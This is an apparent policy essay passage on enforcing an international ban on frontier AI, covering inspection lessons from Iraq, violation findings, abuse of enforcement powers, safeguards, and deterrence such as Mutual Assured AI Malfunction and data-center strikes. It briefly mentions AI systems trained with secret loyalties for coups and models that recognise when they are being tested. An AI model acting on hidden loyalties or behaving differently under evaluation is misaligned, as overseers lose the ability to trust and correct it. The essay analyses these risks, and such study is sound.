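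Iraq's own behavior made the mistake easier. It secretly destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that its leaders then had no good option, because further confessions made an end to sanctions unlikely and continued denials also kept them in place. Officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in 1995, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk on this research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

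A government under an AI ban could get into the same position if it hid chips, then regretted it and scrapped them without witnesses. Its records would always have a gap. Koopmanschap and Barten note that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, so even a government that had always complied might be unable to explain every gap.

### What carries over to AI

Buildings with two possible uses would be at least as big a problem. Tarmiya was supposedly a transformer plant, and Biopreparat could point to its vaccines. A data center that serves customers can use the same chips to train a forbidden model, so even a close inspection of the equipment may not show whether the ban is being broken. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some ways of searching underground can't distinguish a data center from other construction.

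A secret AI project would leave less physical evidence than a nuclear program does. Iraq tried to blow up its magnets, but the metal was too thick, so it buried them in the desert, where inspectors later recovered them. Nuclear work also leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can find long afterward, and ElBaradei's teams sampled air, water, sediment and plants across Iraq to look for them. An AI project, by contrast, can erase its code and model in minutes. A chip that trained a forbidden system looks the same as one that never did, and training leaves no residue for inspectors to sample.

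Missed violations are therefore more likely with AI, and so are false accusations that nobody can refute. An innocent government can't offer a clean sample to prove that its chips weren't used for banned work, so inspectors would need records made while the chips were running. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign a certificate for every job, showing which code and data it used. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features on leading companies' chips, so a forged or missing certificate might cause a new dispute.

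Inspectors could test a company's new model and suspect forbidden research if it was much better than the ban should have allowed. Scher thinks such tests could justify only a closer look, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The tests would also be useless against a project that kept its model secret.

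Other kinds of clues that inspectors used in Iraq would still help them find a covert data center. It may need more electricity than its stated purpose explains, its builders know where it is, and its researchers keep notes. In September 1991, inspectors acting on a tip found the Iraqi bomb program's progress report in a Baghdad office. Blix said in 2003 that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. That preference probably makes even more sense for AI, because so many buildings could hide a small cluster.

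### Who decides that a violation has occurred

A technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff of a treaty organization, could make the finding of a violation. Its staff can examine the evidence closely and have less to gain from a particular answer than a government does. In 2003 international inspectors were much closer to the truth about Iraq than American intelligence was. But inspectors had earlier missed Iraq's program for a decade, and they depend on governments for access and tips. Expertise also can't determine how much doubt is acceptable. When Blix listed what Iraq had and hadn't done, governments on both sides of the argument cited his report in support.

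Member governments could vote instead. They would have to live with the consequences, and a broad majority carries more weight than a staff report. However, governments often vote with their allies. In June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three that voted against.

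The voting rule makes either missed violations or false accusations more likely. If every member must agree, false findings are rare, but a guilty member can block a finding against itself. The consensus rule in the draft AI treaty has this weakness. A member with a veto can also protect a guilty ally. In 2017, Russia blocked the renewal of an international investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto the following year by voting 82 to 24 to let the treaty's technical staff name those responsible.

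In 2003, France said it would veto a resolution authorizing force, and most of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue. They were right that the evidence was inconclusive. A rule that makes it easy to condemn a cheater would also have made it easier to condemn Iraq.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so an accused state needs broad support on the council to block one. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for inspections and require broader agreement to find a state guilty.

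A court would let the accused respond, and judges could ask where each report came from, which might have exposed Curveball. But international cases often last years, and a project with 10,000 H100e could finish a large training run in months. Intelligence agencies would hesitate to reveal their sources in court, and a great power might ignore the judgment, as the United States did in 1986 when the International Court of Justice ruled against it over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. It would be more realistic for a judge to approve searches, as Scher proposes, because that requires only reasonable suspicion.

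If no institution can decide, each state will judge for itself. This is fast, no rival can veto it, and the states with the best intelligence can use that intelligence without revealing it. But it also makes it easier for a government to reach the conclusion it prefers. The Security Council's resolution on Iraq said that the Council's members would receive reports of further breaches "for assessment." Instead, the British government's chief legal adviser asked Prime Minister Tony Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed such breaches, and Blair did so the next day. The Chilcot inquiry could not establish the basis for his answer. The Soviet case shows the opposite bias, since Western governments that wanted good relations with Gorbachev had reason to keep quiet about a proven violation.

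The United States and China would largely judge each other under the draft AI treaty. They could leave themselves less room to see what they want in the evidence by agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach, as Daley proposes. Daley also proposes that a jointly run secretariat compare records and request access.

Iraq provides some evidence that clear limits leave less to argue about. The Security Council had banned missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. In early 2003, a panel of experts calculated that one type exceeded this limit. Iraq disputed the finding, then gave in and began destroying the missiles under supervision. The draft's rule against unregistered clusters above 16 H100e is similarly clear, because inspectors who find one don't have to prove what it was for. Its ban on research that advances general AI capabilities would leave much more to argue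 about.

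## How enforcement powers could be abused

A government could keep all its promises to other governments and still misuse the powers a ban gave it at home. Scher counts political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the major risks of checking for forbidden research, and adds that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly. Companies and states could also use the rules to hold back their rivals, and enforcement officials could keep the forbidden technology for themselves.

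### Spying on citizens

To police restricted research, a government needs to know who the capable researchers are and what they are working on. Scher's catalog includes interviews, informants, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers, and secured offices that ban personal devices. An official who wanted to harass a scientist for political reasons could add the scientist to the watchlist and keep the grounds secret.

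Governments can use a power for purposes other than the one it was created for, as the United States has done with foreign surveillance. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI improperly searched these messages more than 278,000 times, including for information about people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's killing and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

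Human Rights Watch took apart an app used by police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for using unusual amounts of electricity (*China's Algorithms of Repression*, 2019). The app's official purpose was to fight terrorism. A search for hidden chips would give any government a more plausible reason to collect the same data.

Enforcement would harm innocent people even if nobody intended it to. Imagine a government screened 50,000 researchers, 50 of whom were breaking the ban. At the error rates in the earlier example of suspicious sites, the screening would flag 45 violators and about 2,500 innocent people. How badly those 2,500 were harmed would depend on whether they were politely interviewed or lost their jobs.

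Monitoring what AI models read and write would affect far more people, because hundreds of millions discuss their health, work and politics with chatbots. Companies already scan their users' requests for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. A government that controlled the scanning software could also use it to look for dissent. Scher sees little risk of this kind in whistleblower programs.

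### Stopping legitimate research

The draft treaty would let the supervising body define which research is restricted. Scher suggests that researchers in sensitive fields might also have to register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what a line of research will lead to. A reviewer who will be blamed for approving a dangerous idea, but not for rejecting a harmless one, has good reason to reject anything doubtful.

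The ban on research that weakens verification is especially easy to abuse. Someone who discovers that a monitoring device is easy to fool has helped the public, but publishing the flaw would also help cheaters. The supervising body could therefore suppress evidence of its own failures without breaking its rules.

Governments have used similar powers over nuclear physics and cryptography. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret." In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication for six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. Morland wanted to show that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment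 from criticism.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors to publish or discuss their patent applications. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device, and the government withdrew it within two months after protests. Civilian research on encryption survived and now protects online banking. Davida could appeal to colleagues who understood the work and were free to discuss the field, but under a ban on frontier AI, many such colleagues would be under investigation too.

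### Holding back competitors

An agreement to slow down for safety can look like a cartel, because in both cases rivals agree to offer customers less than they could. In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers allege that the slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable.

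The complaint relies heavily on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* takes its title from the phrase that the plaintiffs say described the deal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

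The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but they don't mind if a company slows down on its own or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for safety discussions, but OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

These are allegations, and a few approving posts are weak evidence of a binding deal. But good intentions may be a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe, but the Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

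A ban imposed by governments would solve that legal problem, but it could still protect the leading companies. Under the draft treaty, they could keep selling models trained before the ban, including some that took around 10^26 FLOP. A newcomer could train a model with only 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth as much, and could not use new training methods to make up the difference. Governments could cap prices or make the leaders license their models to others, though licensing would spread the models more widely.

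States could exploit the rules too. The draft would deny non-members any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, which gives them a strong incentive to join. But the United States and China, the only founding members of the Executive Council, could then decide which other countries have an AI industry. Plan A, the scheme for a monitored slowdown, isn't much more democratic. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries in it as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers."

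Scher suggests that the few companies that sell chip-design software could restrict it to approved organizations, which would help enforce a ban on designing better AI chips. But a government with influence over the approvals could also use them to protect its own chipmakers from foreign startups.

The US government has already turned a security rule into a source of income. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a restricted chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The payment did not reduce any security risk the chip posed, and the restriction had been unnecessary if there was no such risk.

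A powerful member can also pressure the inspectors. In 2002, the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, accusing him of mismanagement. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have weakened the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

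### Keeping the forbidden technology

The enforcers would be well placed to break the ban themselves. Most of the world's AI chips would be in declared data centers, and 1 percent of today's stock could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. The supervising body would know the monitoring system's weak points. It would also have copies of any forbidden methods its inspectors had confiscated, possibly the best collection anywhere.

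Officials enforcing the ban might even be able to build advanced systems openly. They could argue that they had to find out what a covert project might achieve, or prepare for the end of the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions might be a development project that the whole world could monitor. A project that began under this monitoring could become secret in an emergency.

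Some countries with special roles under earlier arms treaties have kept weapons that those treaties barred others from having. The Soviet Union, one of three governments that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly ran the largest program that violated it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. More than half a century later, those five still have most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads.

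Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why sole control of advanced AI could be worse than a monopoly on bombs. A dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that do their jobs would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the only systems able to plan a coup, hack an opponent's weapons or design new ones.
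- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or company could order AI systems to obey them personally instead of following the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could train a system to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, and later versions could inherit the loyalty.

A ban that worked would prevent anyone from having exclusive access to frontier AI, because nobody would have it, but exclusive access could become a worse problem than it is today if the enforcers broke the ban. The leading companies are now within months of each other, so rivals could soon match a system that somebody tried to misuse. If the enforcers broke a ban after ten years, everyone else would have models that were ten years old.

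Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could exploit centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if its makers could control it at all. This is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it is less convincing when the alternative is the draft's own worst case, in which two governments direct the inspectors, control most of the chips and agree to ignore their own rules.

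### Bostrom's case for surveillance

People who care about liberty might still accept such powers if the alternative were the destruction of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), set out the best-known version of this argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. **Some inventions may destroy their inventors.** Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys civilization by default, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons could have been one if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.
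2. **The world as it is could not contain a black ball.** States can't reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.
3. **Milder remedies would not be enough.** Halting all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, and others would rediscover a secret. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent, because one such person could be enough.
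4. **General protection therefore needs two new powers.** One is policing that can stop any individual or small group, and the other is global governance that can restrain any state.
5. **These powers must exist in advance.** The warning could be as short as a few hours or days, and building a surveillance system takes years.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag," a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of world output.

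Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is no black ball, though he does not claim that there is one. He defines a black ball as a technology that would kill at least 15 percent of humanity or cut world output by more than half for over a decade. He concludes that the danger is one reason to want more surveillance and global governance, but that other reasons may outweigh it.

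Bostrom's argument gives only limited support to mass surveillance under an AI ban. In a footnote, he treats a race to superintelligence as a case in which powerful actors have incentives to take dangerous risks. For such cases he recommends global governance and doubts that watching citizens would help much, since states with strong control over their populations have fought the bloodiest wars.

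That changes if small groups can build superintelligence. Suppose each capable group has an independent 0.1 percent chance of trying in a given year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one tries is about 1 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 percent. Some of these groups would mean no harm and believe their project was safe.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data supporting Bostrom's premise that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He also warns that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. Data on guns and poisons might not tell us much about a new technology, but governments should want some evidence specific to AI before they restrict liberties because of it.

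The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be as bad as the dangers it was meant to prevent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that totalitarian governments have ended or softened mainly because new leaders believed less firmly in the system and people could see that life was better abroad. A world government would leave no other countries for comparison, and medicine that kept a dictator alive indefinitely would prevent a change of leader. Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, but thought the chance was much higher if a world government formed.

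Bostrom writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unusual lives or opinions, and make everyone else more timid. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad regime might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would make abuse easier, since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. But he adds that designing a system carefully in calm times might keep people from building a worse one in a panic.

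A ban would fall far short of a world government. The United States and China would remain rivals with different political systems, so each would still have places outside its control. The distrust that makes inspections difficult would also protect people from a global tyranny. Giving one body its own army and the right to search anywhere would get around this distrust, but it would also remove that protection.

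How much added risk of tyranny is acceptable depends on how much the ban reduces the risk of extinction. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a ban that cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Scher and colleagues think a ban would lower both risks. A critic who expects the enforcers to abuse their powers might think it would raise the risk of tyranny by more than it lowered the risk of extinction. Neither side has a way to measure how a ban would change the risk of tyranny.

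### Whether a few large chips make mass surveillance unnecessary

Supporters of a ban have a strong argument that enforcing it would not require anything like Bostrom's surveillance collars. Frontier AI needs so many specialized chips that inspectors could watch factories and data centers and leave the public alone. The draft treaty's registration limit is the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, far more computing power than households own.

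This is true of the hardware rules when a ban begins, but the research rules require inspectors to watch people from the start. There may be tens of thousands of relevant researchers, a small share of the population but still many people to cover with interviews, computer monitoring and supervised publication. Scanning what chatbots read and write would also affect the general public, even though the chips are in a few known buildings.

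The hardware rules could also spread to ordinary computers. If training keeps needing less computing power, the registration limit has to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. The table shows how long the limit would take to fall to one H100, and then to an ordinary gaming computer with about a fifth of an H100's speed.

| How fast training gets cheaper | Limit falls from 16 H100e to one | Limit falls to a gaming computer |
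|---|---|---|
| Sixfold every year | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Threefold every year | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| Sixfold every three years | 4.6 years | 7.3 years |
| Sixfold every ten years | 15 years | 24 years |

The real times are probably longer, because many new methods help small clusters less than large ones. But the trend worries both supporters and opponents of a long halt. Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements between states that distrust each other will become impossible once university hardware can train a dangerous system. Preventing that entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions," so Plan A aims to finish its work within a few decades.

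Scher and colleagues also reject monitoring consumer computers, which they doubt is feasible and call "certainly not morally desirable." Avoiding it is one of their main reasons for restricting research. In effect, they would watch tens of thousands of researchers now to avoid watching the owners of hundreds of millions of computers later. If research got past the restrictions, governments would have to choose between giving up the ban and extending surveillance to the public. The draft has no rule to stop them from choosing surveillance.

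### Safeguards and what they cost

Scher and colleagues answer this worry briefly, suggesting multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency. The details matter because almost every safeguard against abuse also makes some violations harder to find.

Scher proposes requiring warrants, so inspectors would have to show evidence to a judge the host country accepts before searching a company's files or a critic's home. But if the judge wrongly refused one justified request in five, a search system that would otherwise catch 90 percent of violators would catch 72 percent, which would be too few in the earlier example, where deterring a government that saw a 2 percent risk of catastrophe required catching 88 percent.

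A judge may also approve searches too readily. The American court that authorizes intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of almost 34,000 requests from 1979 to 2012, although officials revised or withdrew some weak ones first. It normally hears only the government's side. It approved surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser four times, and an inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Having a lawyer with security clearance argue against each search would reduce this problem, but it would add some delay and one more person who could leak.

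**Machines that report only whether the rules are being followed** would keep inspectors from reading trade secrets and private messages. Bostrom suggests a similar system called structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. But software detects only what its designers programmed it to detect, so it would miss an unfamiliar approach to machine intelligence that a curious human inspector might notice.

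Whoever updates the software can also change what it looks for. Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photos on people's phones against a list of known images of child abuse and report only matches. Critics objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the next year. To guard against such changes under a ban, rival states would have to examine every update before it took effect, which would slow the response to new methods of cheating.

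Under **shared control**, no single state can order a search. Suppose five states vote independently, and each supports 95 percent of justified searches and 30 percent of abusive ones.

| Votes needed out of five | Justified searches approved | Abusive searches approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 4 | 98% | 3% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.2% |

Requiring four of the five votes blocks most abuse but few justified searches, while requiring all five blocks almost a quarter of justified searches. Real states vote with their allies, so the protection would be weaker than the table suggests. The draft treaty's first Council has only two members, each with a veto. The veto stops either member from abusing the system against the other, but it doesn't protect a third country or a dissident whom both dislike.

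**Expiry dates** would force governments to justify their powers every few years. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 new surveillance powers an end date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The government used one of the other two to secretly collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed that power repeatedly until Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, and ended the bulk collection when the power next came up for renewal in 2015. An expiry date is most useful when the public knows how officials have used the power.

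Expiry dates on enforcement powers would make the ban less durable. If inspection powers lapse every five years unless renewed, and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, the powers have a 59 percent chance of lasting thirty years. A covert project could also prepare for a gap in inspections. It would be safer if only the most intrusive powers, such as monitoring researchers' computers, expired while the register of chips continued.

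A right of appeal protects people and companies that the supervising body has wrongly accused. The UN Security Council used to freeze the assets of suspected al-Qaeda supporters without giving them a hearing. After European courts objected, it appointed an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the sanctions list. A recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member takes the matter to the full Council. Dozens of people and organizations have got off the list this way.

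If an appeal could delay an inspection by a few weeks, a cheater with a large cluster might finish a training run before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would therefore have to secure the site before hearing objections. The owner of an innocent data center would lose some business in the meantime and would deserve compensation.

**Equal application to the overseers** is the only one of these safeguards that directly targets enforcers who keep the technology for themselves. Powerful states have been reluctant to accept it. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. But President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian reactors to international inspectors, after West Germany and other countries complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation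 Treaty would burden only states without nuclear weapons.

Under an AI ban, Council members' government data centers and any computers the supervising body owns would need the same monitoring as everyone else's. The United States and China could agree to overlook each other's violations, so some inspectors would have to come from other countries. These inspectors would learn how the monitoring works and perhaps who the informants are, and one of them might pass this information to a covert project. The supervising body could withhold informants' names from them until a case was closed, but it could not hide which of its own data centers were busy.

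## Deterring and punishing violations

Once a government breaks the ban, it will carry on until somebody stops it, but others can try to deter it beforehand in two ways. Deterrence by denial convinces a government that a violation would fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that the penalty would outweigh the benefits. In the earlier inequality, denial lowers the project's chance of success and punishment raises the penalty.

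Most of the measures described so far, including the chip register, the inspections and the limits on research, work by denial, which means they make a covert project more likely to fail. Prison terms for researchers punish individuals. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay by David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty, notes that strategists often consider denial less likely than punishment to escalate into war. But a government that badly wants frontier AI may try anyway unless failure is almost certain.

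### The ladder of penalties

Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, countries could disrupt the project by other means. The draft's main text is vague about those means, but a MIRI author who answered objections to the draft wrote that they go as far as destroying AI infrastructure.

| Step | Type of deterrence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
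| Protests and visa bans | Punishment | Too mild when the prize is large |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Punishment | Slow, and costly for the countries that impose them |
| Cutting off chips and chipmaking machines | Denial | The violator's existing chips keep working |
| Cyberattacks and other sabotage | Denial | The project can often recover |
| Destroying data centers | Denial, and punishment if the sites also serve the economy | Could start a war |

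The lower steps suit slow violations. An undeclared cluster of 100 H100e would need about ten months to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which leaves time for a protest, a deadline and some sanctions. A government that seized a million declared H100e could finish a run a thousand times larger in four weeks. Sanctions can take years to lead to an agreement. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran in 2006, nine years before the nuclear deal. The parties to a ban would therefore have to agree in advance which violations justify skipping the lower steps.

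Sanctions between the United States and China would hurt both countries. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need, and the two governments agreed to a truce. They could act together against smaller countries and would have far more leverage over them.

### Strikes as self-defense

MIRI has long argued that a ban needs the threat of force behind it. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The MIRI author who answered objections to the treaty expects that once leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they will demand that other countries accept monitoring and will destroy the AI infrastructure of any that refuse. The leaders would see this as self-defense and do it even at the risk of military retaliation.

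The argument depends on how likely leaders think extinction is. Suppose a strike has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and a leader considers such a war half as bad as extinction. The strike then makes sense only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. A leader who thinks the project has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone could easily conclude that a strike would do this, but one who puts the chance at 5 percent could not, even if the strike were certain to end the project.

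This makes the threat believable when it comes from a frightened government. But the most important governments to deter are those that don't share that fear, since those that do would have little wish to cheat. A government without that fear would probably see the strike as an attempt to cripple its economy and respond accordingly.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, others would respond with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on its data centers. The three argued that this threat would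 deter every state from trying.

They presented MAIM as both a description of the world and a policy. They argued that because states already have the motive and the means, states should make the threats orderly, with known warning steps, talks about red lines, and inspections. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion," in which many AI systems do AI research without human help.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial. It works only if rivals can see the project, do it lasting damage and make the threat believable, and if the target backs down instead of fighting.

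Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. MIRI doubts that rivals could count on having that much time. AI's share of the research also grows gradually, so a state can always present the next step as a small one. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew in 2026, and no foreign government is known to have treated any point in that growth as a red line, which supports this objection.

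Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. But the automation of AI research is harder to detect than a blackout because it happens inside a company. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, counts a clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work.

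MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project it can't detect without those inspections.

States could attack a project that violates the ban, but they would find it hard to do lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most AI companies have weak security. But a developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never stopped them.

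Bombing does not solve this problem either. In one detailed model of strikes on computing hardware, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years, even when the attacker kept destroying new data centers. Destroying 90 percent of a country's chips in a single attack caused a much shorter delay, because factories soon replaced them and the government could give the surviving chips to its leading company. Attacks on chip factories worked best years before superintelligence, when leaders would have the least evidence of danger.

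A ban would improve these odds, since other members could cut off the violator's supply of new chips. Even so, a strike would have to destroy nearly all of the chips the violator already had. A country with two million H100e could perform 10^27 operations in about two weeks. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the chips, the same run would take five months. To keep the run out of reach for ten years, the attacker would have to destroy about 99.6 percent, even if methods did not improve.

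Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that even a credible threat might not deter a state, because it loses its project whether it gives the project up or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if a state raced anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and it would reveal its intentions by continuing through the early, milder attacks.

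Rehman's objection is weaker under a ban, because members that comply keep their data centers and can go on running existing models. A member that gets bombed loses those data centers as well as the forbidden project.

Leaders may still think the other side is bluffing. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, and that bombing a rival's civilian data centers is far outside current norms. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norms to change, as they did for nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state could also show it was serious by starting with small attacks.

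**Backing down.** Delaney considers a case where China threatens an American project. Most Americans would prefer a settlement to a world war, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But giving in could look weak, and the United States might have publicly committed to retaliating.

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described. The estimates are one person's judgment, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step it depends on is more likely than not.

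Hendrycks and Khoja reply that warnings about war apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable argument for MAIM over an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't show that MAIM is better than a ban. The two sides are closer than they appear. Hendrycks and Khoja believe wary rivals would accept a halt only if somebody could detect and stop violations, and they see deterrence as a route to such agreements. MIRI wants the red line moved back to chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor, and the draft treaty puts it roughly there.

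### Data centers the other side can destroy

If deterrence depends on being able to hit a rival's computers, states could deliberately make their own easy to hit. Delaney lists steps that would make MAIM safer, including building data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a general war. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree to each put their newest computers where the other could destroy them, an arrangement the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction."

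This would partly solve the breakout problem. A government that seized its declared chips would need weeks to finish a large training run, while the other side could destroy the chips in hours. The attacker wouldn't have to get past air defenses deep inside a nuclear power's territory, and both governments would have agreed beforehand on what an attack meant. The violator would probably destroy the other side's exposed computers in return, so both would lose the services their computers provided.

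A hidden stock could turn this arrangement to one side's advantage. Suppose each side has 10 million H100e in exposed data centers, and the first side has hidden another 280,000 while the second has hidden another 20,000. Before an attack, the first side has about 2.6 percent more computing power than the second. If each destroys the other's exposed computers, the first side is left with 14 times as much as the second.

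Hidden chips that hardly mattered in peacetime would therefore decide who was ahead after a mutual attack. The side with more of them would have less to fear from such an attack and might even want one. If the other side suspected this, it would hesitate to carry out its threat. Uncertainty about who has more would also make governments hesitate, because each can imagine that its rival is the one with 280,000 hidden chips.

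New production would eventually reduce the advantage of having more hidden chips. The side with fewer could rebuild within a few years if it controlled working factories, but only if the hidden project didn't succeed first. The exposed factories would then become targets too. Mutual exposure therefore works well against open breakout, but it makes the search for hidden chips more important.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

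Governments have bombed nuclear programs several times, and the results have been mixed.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later.

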